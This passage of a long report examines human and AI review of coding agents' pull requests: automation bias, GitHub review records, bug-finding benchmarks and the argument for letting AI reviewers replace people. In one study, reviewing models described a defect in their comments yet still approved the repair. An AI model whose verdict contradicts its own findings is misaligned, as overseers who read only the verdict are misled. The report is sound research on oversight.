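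The target probably mattered too. It rewarded merged pull requests but not careful review, so a reviewer who held up a change also delayed a colleague's progress toward the target. He et al. found little sign that pull request authors gamed the target, but their checks didn't cover reviewers.

Agents may not be the only cause of less thorough review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public codebases before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same changes occurred among 228 developers in codebases without agent activity, which suggests a wider trend. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace in a public codebase, so some of this comparison group may have used it too. In the codebases with agents, pull request descriptions also became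 76.8 percent longer after agents began contributing, which gives reviewers more claims to check.

Average cycle time can mislead because it can fall even when review gets slower. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, the number of pull requests rose and cycle times fell across more than 700 companies. Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish data and found that approval took longer. Both findings can be true, because Jellyfish describes a trend and doesn't compare adopters with other firms. If Jellyfish measures cycle time from when an engineer begins work, faster coding can also outweigh slower review, and changes that skip review bring the average down further.

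### Why flat bug and revert counts don't settle the question of quality

At He and colleagues' firm, the share of pull requests that were reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. Reverts are a common sign of faulty code, so one would expect their share to rise if review became so much thinner. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though their estimate was a slight decrease. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't establish that review still works.

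One reason is that the rate of escaped errors depends on both the code and the reviewers. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a bug and reviewers catch half of them, so 5 reach users. Agents then raise the number of changes to 300, of which only 5 percent contain a bug, but the overloaded reviewers catch none. Now 15 bugs reach users. The rate is 5 percent both times, although review has stopped working and users meet three times as many bugs. (Chen and Stratton's count per developer would at least reveal the tripling, provided that people report the bugs.)

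Rapid growth also makes reverts look rarer than they are. A revert comes some time after the change it undoes, so most of a month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. If the number of changes doubles in the meantime, a true rate of 2 percent appears as 1 percent. At He and colleagues' firm, the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, but reverts fell as a share of all pull requests because pull requests rose faster, to 1.8 times.

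Engineers may also have stopped reverting many of their mistakes. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, fixing a faulty change is often easier than undoing it, especially once other code depends on it. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level. Some may have cleared up old faults that nobody had time for before, while others may have repaired new code from agents. He and colleagues had no tickets to distinguish the two. They found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier.

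Finally, both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. A wrong invoice in the shop's yearly settlement might go unnoticed until January, and a security hole might stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Chen and Stratton's paper has no data on outages, but one of the 21 people they interviewed mentioned a company that began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages.

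### Five agents' code in the 90 days after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looks for later problems in public codebases. It covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and tracks the merged ones for 90 days. The merge percentages in this table come from the study's totals.

| Author | Share merged | Median lines changed | Share of merged changes reverted |
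|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The agents have since improved so much that the ranking is of little use to a buyer today, but Kraishan's conclusion is still a good reason not to treat all AI-written code alike.

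The revert figures are rough. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit to its most heavily edited file had a message that looked like a revert. That commit may have undone somebody else's work on the same file, and the method misses faulty code that an engineer rewrote without reverting the change. The comparison with people also uses different sets of codebases. The human pull requests came from 810 codebases, where all five agents together had opened 9,750 pull requests. The revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756, so many of those came from other codebases, where reverts may be less common whoever writes the code.

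Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the most heavily edited file for every 100 lines in the original change. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 against 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request was almost ten times as long, so dividing by length makes its churn look small. Multiplying each median by the median pull request length gives roughly 2.5 later commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. Kraishan also compared the number of later commits directly and found a negligible difference.

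The amount and speed of review varied by agent. Among the pull requests with review records, Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. This wait may have more to do with the length of Claude Code's changes than with distrust of the agent.

Because Kraishan tracked only merged changes, the revert rates reflect the work of reviewers as well as agents. People turned down or abandoned more than half of Copilot's pull requests, and the ones they merged fared about as well as people's own. Copilot may have produced many bad changes that reviewers caught, or many harmless drafts that nobody wanted. To tell which, researchers need to give reviewers changes with known errors and count how many errors they miss.

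## How well people catch errors in agents' work

Reviewers miss errors for ordinary reasons, such as difficult code or a long queue. They may also miss them because an agent's work looks finished and its report is worded confidently, which makes checking seem unnecessary. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A firm needs to know which problem it has, because hiring more reviewers will shorten the queue but won't stop them from trusting the agent's work too much.

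### Over-trust and the reasoned choice not to check

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on two standard works about automation in general that predate coding agents. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and automation* (1997) distinguishes misuse, relying on a machine too much, from disuse, not using it when it would have helped. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) argues that people should trust a system only as far as its abilities in the task at hand justify, which is called calibrated trust. If an agent gets 99 percent of spelling corrections right but only 70 percent of database changes, a reviewer with calibrated trust will spend far longer checking the database changes.

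An engineer might skip a check out of over-trust, believing the agent is nearly always right, or might know the agent's error rate and decide that the check isn't worth the time. The second decision would be reasonable for the settlement program when an escaped error took up only 20 hours, because no checking was worth its time in that case.

These two engineers would behave the same way until missed errors became more serious. If a missed error wasted 200 hours, the engineer who knew the error rate would start checking, but the one who overrated the agent might not.

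A strict reviewer can stop many errors without being good at spotting them. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain an error, and a reviewer who can't tell good changes from bad rejects half of all changes at random. On average, the reviewer rejects ten bad changes and 40 good ones. A useful experiment therefore has to count both the bad changes that people accept and the good ones that they reject.

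### Experiments on labels and complexity

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit that a reviewer on GitHub can accept with one click. They varied whether the revision was right or wrong, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

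Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically significant evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. The complexity result is significant at the 5 percent level, which establishes its direction but not its size.

The result for labels is reasonable evidence against a large bias for or against anything marked "AI", at least for small edits, but the experiment could easily have missed a bias of five percentage points. If half the participants saw each label and acceptance rates were near 50 percent, the difference between the two groups would be uncertain by about ten points either way. If only half of the participants judged a wrong revision, the uncertainty for wrong revisions would be about 14 points.

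Reviewers can let errors through because a change is complex, even without automation bias. In the worked example, the reviewer knew exactly how often the agent erred but still let far more errors through when checking was slower. Reviewers may miss more of agents' errors simply because agents submit changes that take more effort to understand. Length is one source of complexity, and Claude Code's pull requests in Kraishan's data were far longer than people's.

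Two smaller and older experiments did find that labels matter. Rahman and colleagues report that Huang, Leach and others (2020) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they judged pull requests. The students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-made slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before language models were common.

Tang and others (2024) had 28 students repair short pieces of code written by a language model, with or without telling them where the code came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that telling participants led them to search and verify more, which gave them more evidence for their repairs but increased their mental workload.

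Tang's result is compatible with the one from Singh and colleagues. A person repairing code has time to act on a warning, whereas a person deciding on a one-click edit may accept or reject it before looking further. The experiments also made different comparisons. Tang compared disclosure with no disclosure, while Singh and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to compare reviews with and without disclosure using their own tools and queues. That is sensible, because neither experiment tested reviewers who had a backlog of long pull requests.

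AI can also affect a review by directing the reviewer's attention. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals reviewed code, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. When they had one, they concentrated on the places it mentioned and found no more high-severity faults than without it. An agent's summary of its own change may have a similar effect. In the double delivery charge example, a reviewer might study the two pages that the summary describes and never think of the telephone orders. The experiment didn't test summaries, so this is only a guess.

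People object to faults that automated tests miss. METR asked maintainers of public codebases to judge agents' changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repair tasks. The maintainers did not know who had written the changes. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the agents' changes, depending on the model. But they approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes that METR already knew to be good.

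The agents' approval rate is between a third and a half, which rises to between a half and three-quarters after adjusting for that general strictness. Newer agents would probably do better. A maintainer may reject working code for its style, so a rejection isn't necessarily a caught error. METR's comparison also doesn't show how many real errors the maintainers missed.

### Polished output and fact-checking

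Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, with those in which it didn't. Users who received an artifact were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They were also 3.7 points less likely to check facts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. The sample contained nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, 12.3 percent of which included an artifact. It covered Claude's users in general, many of whom aren't programmers.

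The usual view is that polished output makes people less careful. Crosley, in *Anthropic Measured What Works. My Hooks Enforce It*, suggests that this happens because people tend to judge whatever is easy to take in as more likely to be true. If so, people would place some trust in clean code before examining what it does.

This explanation fits the data, but so do more mundane ones. Anthropic didn't vary how polished the output was, and people who ask for a working program differ from people who ask a question. The Decoder notes that users gave more precise instructions when they wanted an artifact, which may have left less to question afterwards. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges that users may also have checked the output elsewhere. This possibility is serious for code, because the natural way to check a program is to run it, which leaves no trace in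 the conversation. The index is therefore weak evidence of automation bias among code reviewers.

### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers say they are much warier of AI than Singh and colleagues' result would suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. When asked to compare the two directly, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes, 27.6 percent required about the same and 11.3 percent required less.

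| Respondents' answer | For people's changes | For AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If doubt remains: block the change until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
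| If doubt remains: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The last three rows cover cases where part of a change is probably right but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. Most respondents would ask for evidence or openly accept the risk if a person had done the work, but the most common answer for an AI's work was to block the change.

Respondents selected an average of 2.9 methods for checking difficult logic in AI-authored changes and 3.0 for people's work, but the mix of methods differed. For AI-authored changes, 65.0 percent would run or inspect tests, compared with 52.1 percent for people's work, and 20.5 percent would rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11.1 percent. Fewer would ask for clarification. Respondents would use tests more for AI-authored changes but trust them less as grounds for approval, which is consistent because an agent's tests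 can reflect its misunderstandings.

Of the respondents who explained why AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1 percent mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. One wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer has to work out alone why something looks odd.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution about changes that had already passed automated checks. For all eight kinds of change in the survey, respondents were less willing to accept an AI-authored version without further explanation than a human-authored one. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and didn't vary reliably with respondents' experience.

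Both surveys probably exaggerate the difference authorship makes. Their questions about people's changes always came before those about AI-authored ones, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats its gaps as upper bounds for this reason, and because only its question about AI mentioned an additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues found more than 3,300 developers with public e-mail addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses in all. Those who replied may hold stronger views than those who didn't.

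Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. All but one said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1 percent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. These figures aren't error rates, because a developer who had one such lapse in a thousand changes is still counted. Most experienced programmers have probably accepted a colleague's bug too.

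Respondents who said they read AI-generated code carefully also reported less automation bias and fewer accepted bugs. Careful reading may prevent bugs, or people who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer lapses. Having written the code or sharing the team's conventions predicted whether developers understood it, but seniority didn't.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work and found that they considered the price of running the model when deciding what to accept. Developers may therefore accept some unverified code because another attempt costs money, not necessarily because they trust the model too much.

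### What the record on GitHub shows

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did with 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public codebases, from the same collection that Kraishan used. GitHub shows no review for 20,621 of them (61.4 percent). Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 (58.8 percent), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.1 percent), and both reviewed 4,034 (31.1 percent). The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for mixed reviews, but that doesn't match its own counts.

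A person therefore took a visible part in reviewing only 15.9 percent of the agents' pull requests. This share looks less like wholesale over-trust when compared with how people's work is reviewed in the same codebases. The table gives shares of all pull requests in codebases that had both agents' and people's pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
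|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in those written by people. The low overall figure comes from the remaining codebases, where, judging by the counts, people took part in only about 10 percent of agents' pull requests. Many of these codebases may have one person who instructs the agent and merges the result, with no colleague to review it.

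On agents' pull requests, 25.9 percent of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6 percent on people's pull requests. Not counting these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent's pull request and 0.74 per person's. They may have examined agents' work less thoroughly.

An instruction to an agent may also come from careful reading. A reviewer who notices a missing delivery charge can tell a colleague about it or tell the agent to fix it, but Duma and colleagues' classifier would count only the message to the colleague as human review. When the instructions are included, the gap is much smaller, at 0.60 comments against 0.75. The human-review category also includes messages such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), and the study doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

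Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny, worse code or merely that agents reply within minutes. In a study of one firm, He and colleagues found no such increase for AI-labelled pull requests.

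### Why stated caution and recorded behaviour differ

Most surveyed reviewers say they demand more evidence from AI than from people, yet on GitHub people visibly took part in reviewing equally often whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Some of this gap comes from comparing different groups at different times. The GitHub data end in July 2025, while the surveys appeared in October 2026, after reviewers had another year to learn where agents go wrong. The surveys also asked reviewers to compare AI and human authors directly. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, participants instead judged a particular revision, and the authorship label made no clear difference.

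A more worrying explanation is that the caution people describe depends on noticing a reason for doubt. Reviewers who distrust agents and sincerely intend to block any change they can't verify may still accept a wrong one because it looks right. For the deletion of the Swiss rounding branch, the reviewer would see a correct citation and passing tests, and might never consider blocking the change.

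A heavier workload makes weak review more likely. Drawing on practitioners' published opinions, Agarwal and colleagues describe how plausible-looking code and fatigue weaken review and a growing workload reduces reviewers' motivation. This evidence is opinion, but it fits the record of the firm that He and colleagues studied, where silent approvals increased with workload.

Some of the caution may also be real but not show up in comments, because a reviewer can block a change without commenting, by never merging it. In Kraishan's data, every agent except Codex had a smaller share of its pull requests merged than people did, though worse code or abandoned drafts could also explain the difference.

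A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked at the change. Gullstrand Heander (2025) asked ten participants to think aloud during 34 code reviews, and they described steps that don't require a comment. They began by establishing the context and reason for the change, then analysed it and planned the rest of the review. Along the way they decided whether to look for more information, run the code on their own machine or check the results of automated tests.

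Comment counts may be especially misleading for agents' work. When Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by time spent, they ranked running the code about one place higher for AI-authored changes and writing feedback lower by almost as much. If their answers are accurate, reviewers leave fewer comments on agents' changes even when they check them thoroughly. The engineer who instructed the agent may also have read and tested the code before opening the pull request.

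Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because their data could not distinguish silent approval from no review. They acknowledge that maintainers may have inspected many of these changes. In the codebases where both humans and agents wrote pull requests, people may have examined nearly all of the agents' pull requests, or somewhat fewer than 30 percent if some of the recorded comments were only thanks.

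## Whether AI reviewers can replace human checking

People take a visible part in reviewing only some of agents' changes, and they accept more wrong ones when the code is complex. A firm might therefore do better to have a second agent check the first one's work. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that for most changes the second agent should replace the human reviewer altogether. The argument, published in June 2026, has three premises:

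- Agents can serve every goal of code review more cheaply than people can, and for many more changes.
- Human review of agents' code gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests.
- Human review doesn't scale, so the faster agents write, the longer the queue grows and the hastier the reviews become.

Monperrus concludes that an agent's approval is enough for the vast majority of changes, including small features, bug fixes, refactoring and updates to third-party libraries. People would step in when the reviewing agent reports that it is unsure, or when a change is high-risk, introduces a new architecture or affects regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

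The paper contains no new experiment. Its main evidence of agents' ability is that they solve more than 80 percent of SWE-bench tasks, but those tasks measure how well agents repair code, not how well they find faults in another author's code. Testing how well they find faults requires code changes with known bugs.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built such a test, CRBugBench, in October. (A lights-off factory can run in the dark because nobody works there.) The 1,000 tasks in CRBugBench come from 98 public codebases, and each task contains one known bug.

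In half of the tasks, a person caught the bug during review. The researchers found these bugs by searching for review comments that pointed out a bug and that the code's author then acted on, and they used the version of the code the reviewer had commented on. In the other half, the bug escaped review and somebody fixed it later. To find the source of such a bug, the researchers took the lines that the fix deleted or changed, used Git's blame command to find the commits that had last edited them, and picked the pull request responsible for most of those lines. The last edit to a faulty line can be a harmless tidy-up, so a language model then checked whether the pull request had introduced the bug. The researchers inspected 40 of the bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real and detectable. The method can't trace a bug whose fix only added code, so the second half probably contains too few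 bugs caused by missing code.

The reviewing agent gets the codebase as it stood at the time, the change and its description. It has no access to the internet or to later history, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most severe first. Three language models from different companies then judge whether a finding matches the known bug, and the majority decides. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' on a sample of 40 reviews.

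The main score is the share of known bugs that appear among an agent's first five findings (its recall at five). The overall column is the average of the two halves.

| Reviewing model | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Overall | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
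| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is only five months older than Claude Opus 5, and models newer than either would presumably do better still.

Yang and colleagues made another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases belonging to one company, which no model could have seen in training, and agents performed up to 25.5 percent worse on them. In the public tasks, 46.1 percent of the bugs were visible from the diff alone, compared with 22.8 percent in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The smaller share of bugs visible from the diff accounts for about a fifth of the drop in performance, and unfamiliar business rules may account for much of the remainder.

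When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They seldom ran the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described its intended behavior. An AI reviewer can therefore make the same mistake as a hurried person and treat the author's description as evidence that the code is correct.

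### What people and agents catch together

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50 percent of the bugs, the best agent alone 71.9 percent, and the two together 82.1 percent. The figure for people is not a measurement of their ability. It is 50 percent because the researchers selected 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that people had missed. The combined figure adds the agent's share of the missed ones:

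50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

If the researchers had selected 800 bugs that people had caught and 200 that they had missed, people would have scored 80 percent, the agent about 76.5 percent, and both together about 92.8 percent. Because the scores depend on this mix, the benchmark can't show whether agents find more bugs than people do. The researchers' search found nearly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, but those numbers depend on their filters, and nobody can count the bugs that are still undiscovered.

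Claude Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the bugs that had escaped human review, which is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer. It missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that people had caught, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with it would miss roughly that share of the bugs they catch. Monperrus could reply that this share is shrinking fast, since Claude Opus 4.6 had missed 40.9 percent of the same bugs. The types of bug found also support Monperrus's case. Agents did relatively better on severe bugs and on those that make software unreliable, while people did better on those that make it hard to maintain.

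The sum also assumes that people given an AI review would still find everything they used to find. The 2024 experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* gives reason to doubt this, because people concentrated on the places that the AI review mentioned. GPT-4's reviews listed an average of 42 percent of the planted faults. People who started from these reviews found a median of 50 percent, the same as people who worked alone. A third group started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault.

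GPT-4 is long obsolete, so its recall is only of historical interest. The result for the complete reviews is more relevant today because it doesn't depend on how good the model was. People who received them kept nearly all the listed faults but did not save significant time, since they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate saving. The researchers suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

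An even older trial at Google also found no saving. In July 2023, the company gave about half its developers automated comments on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews lasted, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds they took.

### The cost of false alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every line would have perfect recall but be useless. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. Each task has only one known bug, so the other findings may be real bugs, quibbles or mistakes.

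AI reviewers that catch similar shares of faulty code can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed modules written in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. If a team submits 100 changes, 90 of them correct, and a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, a reviewer that rejects 2 percent of correct changes creates about 36 minutes of work, while one that rejects 59 percent creates nearly 18 hours.

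This complicates the claim that agents review more cheaply. A review by Claude Opus 5 costs less than two minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. But if the engineer then spends five minutes on each of six findings, the total comes to over $50. Monperrus also says that human review now takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours, citing the study of Google by Sadowski and colleagues. But the median in that study, 2.6 hours a week, is about 6.5 percent of a 40-hour week.

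Monperrus answers that agents can repair what they find without taking up anyone's time. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewing model, which could not run code, either kept it or replaced it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the work of Codex with GPT-5.5, the share of correct solutions rose from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, the share fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, because Codex repaired three solutions and broke 13. Claude did slightly better alone than when it reviewed Codex's drafts, so the gain may come from having the stronger model solve the problem. A reviewer that could run tests would probably have broken fewer solutions.

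### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a faulty change. As a safeguard, Monperrus proposes running several agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring all of them to approve. How much this helps depends on how often the agents miss the same bugs.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss a given bug with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Now take a case in between, where 20 percent of bugs depend on a fact that neither reviewer knows. Both always miss these, and each misses 12.5 percent of the others independently, which still makes 30 percent in total. The chance that both miss a bug is then

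0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125

or about 21 percent. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower it only to 20.2 percent, and no number of them could bring it below 20. But a person who knows the business and catches half of the bugs in the shared blind spot would lower it from 21 percent to about 11, even if that person found nothing else.

Real AI reviewers do seem to miss many of the same errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang studied 90 repairs that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and the researchers' own inspection. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every repair at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

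Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong repairs. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, accepting 25 of the 55 wrong repairs and rejecting two of the 35 correct ones. If one incoming repair in six is wrong, as among Django repairs that pass the original tests, 91.2 percent of the repairs this reviewer accepts would be correct, compared with 83.3 percent of all incoming repairs.

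Two of the reviewers missed many of the same errors. Of the 55 wrong repairs, Opus at medium effort rejected 29, and Haiku, a much cheaper model, rejected 27 at high effort. They rejected 22 in common, and both missed 21. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 13. Requiring both to approve would have stopped just five more wrong repairs than Opus alone. Some of the overlap may arise because the two models come from the same company, but some must come from the repairs themselves, since any two reviewers will tend to miss the hardest errors.

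These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, a language model judged that the original bug report didn't require the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the other 23. In 111 of the 290 acceptances of wrong repairs, the reviewing model described the defect in its comments but still passed the repair. A person reading those comments might have stopped some of those repairs, but a system that reads only the verdict would not have. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses this kind of AI approval, though the results don't favour that approach.

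A model from another company might miss different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by an outside model together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of the original model's reviews also lack its raw output, which makes them hard to verify.

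Results on CRBugBench don't support mixing models either. When Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, overall recall rose from 57.3 to 60.8 percent. Combining reviews by three different models gave 59.8 percent. Instructing a single GPT-5.6 Sol to report its findings more comprehensively gave about 62.7 percent, at no extra cost. The agent that merged the reviews may have dropped some correct findings. A team that kept every objection might therefore gain more from combining reviews, but it would also get more false alarms.

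### Rules that the code doesn't contain

Using a different model as the reviewer can't help if no model has the relevant information. In March, Zietsman (2026) argued that an AI reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself, because it has no description of what the code was meant to do. Three small experiments tested this with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time. Its results varied much more when the code was wrong only under a rule from a particular industry.

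In the last experiment, four AI reviewers each examined five functions five times and caught the bug in 57 of the 100 runs. All four caught an error in an electricity bill every time, but none ever caught a breach of a hospital coding rule that forbids recording an external cause, such as a fall, as a patient's main diagnosis. Another function had swapped the reserve fuel requirements for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). Claude missed the swap in all five runs and each time stated that the swapped figures were the official rule. Gemini caught it every time, so using a different model sometimes helps.

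Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because the tests targeted known bugs. The panel also included none of the newest models in CRBugBench, such as Claude Opus 5, and five functions are far too few to estimate how often such bugs occur. Zietsman didn't test any people, and a programmer who had never worked with hospital records would presumably miss the diagnosis rule too, so the experiments show the value of knowing the rule, not necessarily the value of human review.

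In one early round of the experiments, the descriptions inside the code accidentally stated the industry rules, so Claude could find the bugs by comparing the code with those descriptions. Zietsman had to remove the rules and start again. A team that writes its rules down where agents can read them may therefore need fewer people to check for breaches, although somebody still has to make sure the rules are right.

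Monperrus allows for this problem by keeping human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. But those changes are hard to recognise. The reviewing agent may not flag them, just as Claude gave no sign of doubt about the fuel reserves. In the case of the Swiss rounding branch, a second agent reading the same files would, like the first, have no access to the timetable on the server or to a colleague's memory of the second Swiss client. It would probably approve the deletion, and the change would look routine to the team.

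### The goals besides finding bugs

Monperrus's first premise covers every goal of review, not just finding defects. The claim is easiest to accept for common standards, since automated tools already enforced many of them before agents existed. To spread knowledge, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change is merged. Monperrus also lists shared awareness as a goal but never separately explains how agents would provide it.

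*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that people and agents comment differently, based on 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. The conversations date from 2022 to November 2025, so the agents are at least a year old. More than 95 percent of the agents' opening comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31 percent of their opening comments asked questions about it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" When they reviewed agents' code, 17 percent did. Between 4 and 6 percent of people's comments shared knowledge of the project.

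A question like this can reveal a bug, but it also teaches the reviewer something and makes the author think again. An agent's written explanation does neither unless somebody reads it. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people learn from each other, and suggests replacing them with pair programming (two people writing code together) and mentoring. Those could work, but they also take people's time, which Monperrus's cost comparison doesn't include.

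Developers also adopted only 16.6 percent of the code edits that agents suggested, compared with 56.5 percent of those from people. Agents made more than three times as many suggestions, however, so developers adopted about as many edits from agents (14,600) as from people (14,500). For each agent edit they adopted, they had to pass over about five others.

The adoption rates understate how often agents noticed a real problem. The researchers examined 383 agent suggestions that somebody had replied to but nobody had adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the developer fixed the problem another way, so the agent may have been right that something needed changing. Developers may also ignore a correct suggestion more readily when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a colleague. The rates are also weak evidence about agents checking each other,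 because agents reviewed an agent's code in only 0.3 percent of the conversations, and that code was nearly always their own.

### Whether human review gives any assurance

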